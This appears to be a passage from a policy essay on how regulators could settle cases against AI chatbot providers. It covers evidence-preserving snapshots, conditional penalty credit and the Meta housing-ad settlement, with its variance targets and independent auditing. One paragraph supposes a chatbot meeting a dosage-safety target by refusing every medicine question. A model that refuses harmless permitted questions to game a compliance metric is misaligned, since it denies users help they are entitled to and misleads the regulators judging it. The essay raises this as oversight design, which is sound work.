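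Closing a case without a finding makes it harder for consumers to sue over the breach. EU law lets consumers who sue as a group use an authority's final infringement decision as evidence, but a commitments decision without a finding gives them no comparable evidence. Someone who relied on a false answer from DeepSeek therefore has to prove the breach from the beginning. The company also keeps a clean record, so if it breaks the same rule again, a regulator that punishes repeat offenders more severely may have to treat the second breach as the first.

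An authority can avoid much of this by using settlements instead of commitments. Ofcom's settlement discount also saves time, but the company has to admit the breach to get it. Companies will resist because the admission exposes them to private claims, and some cases that would have ended in commitments will go on for years. That delay is reasonable when people have suffered serious harm, but less so when the complaint is about a missing warning in Italian.

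Fixes can also destroy evidence. Suppose two providers receive the same complaint about dosage advice. One overwrites its model that night, and the other spends an hour saving a copy first. If the regulator considers only how quickly the bad answers stopped, it will reward the first provider, even though overwriting the model made the complaint impossible to investigate.

### Credit only for a fix that preserves evidence

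A regulator could give full credit only if the provider took a snapshot before the repair and recorded the change in its version log. None of the penalty rules above mentions snapshots, but several would allow this condition. The Justice Department already requires companies to preserve relevant documents and keep business records. European authorities and Ofcom could treat a snapshot as part of cooperation and announce this in guidance, so that engineers know about it before the next emergency.

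Saving a copy first rarely delays a fix for long. The condition could make an exception for real emergencies. A small company that rents its model would have to save only the components it controls.

A harder problem is that the credit may be smaller than the penalty the evidence would add. If a provider expects £2 million off its penalty for keeping the snapshot, but expects tests of the snapshot to add £5 million, it will do better to delete the snapshot and forgo the credit. The condition therefore works only alongside a duty to preserve the snapshot, with a penalty for deletion that exceeds what the provider could gain by deleting it.

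With both in place, conditional credit seems worth adopting. An honest provider can prove when its fix went live, which Youngtek could not do, and the regulator can compare the old and new versions to measure the fix's effect.

### The Meta housing settlement

Volkswagen's cars still polluted far too much on the road after its recall, which is a good reason to test a fix before giving credit for it. The FDA likewise doesn't close a warning letter based only on a company's promise to fix the problem. For software that chooses its own outputs, one of the most useful examples to follow is Meta's June 2022 settlement with the Justice Department.

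The government alleged that Facebook's advertising system discriminated in housing. An advertiser chose a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then decided which people in it saw the advertisement, partly using data related to race and sex. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and denied wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a new system that would make the people who saw each advertisement more similar to those eligible to see it.

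In January 2023 the two sides agreed on how to measure this. The measure, called variance, is the difference between the make-up of the eligible audience and that of the audience shown the advertisement. If women were half of the eligible audience but received 62% of the views, the variance for sex was 12 percentage points. By 31 December 2023 Meta had to meet these targets for housing advertisements with more than 300 views:

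| Characteristic | Largest variance that counts as a success | Share of advertisements that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% |

The minimum number of views keeps chance from distorting the results. If an advertisement has 30 views and the eligible audience is half women, a neutral system will exceed the 10-point limit about one time in five. With 300 views, it will exceed the limit less than one time in 2,000.

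The consulting firm Guidehouse independently checked the results. Meta had to give Guidehouse the information it needed, and the federal court in New York could settle disputes. Guidehouse publicly reported that Meta met the targets. This was stronger evidence than Meta's own assurance, because Guidehouse compared internal data with targets that both sides had set in advance.

But meeting the targets did not guarantee that more people saw housing advertisements. In a study published in 2025, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying advertisements. They found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement counted views rather than individuals, and allowed Meta to reduce a disparity by showing an advertisement less to the favoured group. It also set no limit on how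 skewed the advertisements that missed a target could be, and for race these could make up to 190 of every 1,000 that counted.

A chatbot provider could game a target in a similar way. If an order requires only that no more than one in 1,000 answers contain dangerous dosage advice, the provider can comply by refusing every question about medicines. The order should therefore also limit how many harmless questions the chatbot refuses, and require results to be reported separately for high-risk drugs or groups of users.

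A settlement might give the blood-pressure chatbot's provider three months to reach the one-in-1,000 limit on its website and six months in its phone app. The chatbot could refuse at most 2% of harmless dosage questions. An outside tester would write new questions for each round and ask enough of them to detect a failure rate as low as one in 1,000. Some rounds would be unannounced and use accounts the provider could not identify. The tester should have no other business with the provider, and the regulator should choose the tester even if the provider pays.

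The regulator could grant half the agreed reduction when the provider signs, and the other half after six months of results within the limits. It could also require a retest whenever the provider changes the weights, system prompt or dosage filter. The reopening clause should define failure specifically, for example as two unannounced rounds of testing in a row above the limit, because a term like "material change" could describe almost any release. If the case reopens, the provider should have to hand over the snapshots and version log for the whole period since the settlement.

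The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the settlement took effect. A fixed end date gives a company certainty, but a chatbot may run on a different model by then. Its provider could instead earn release from the order by passing the tests on several successive models, with the order lasting perhaps five years at most.
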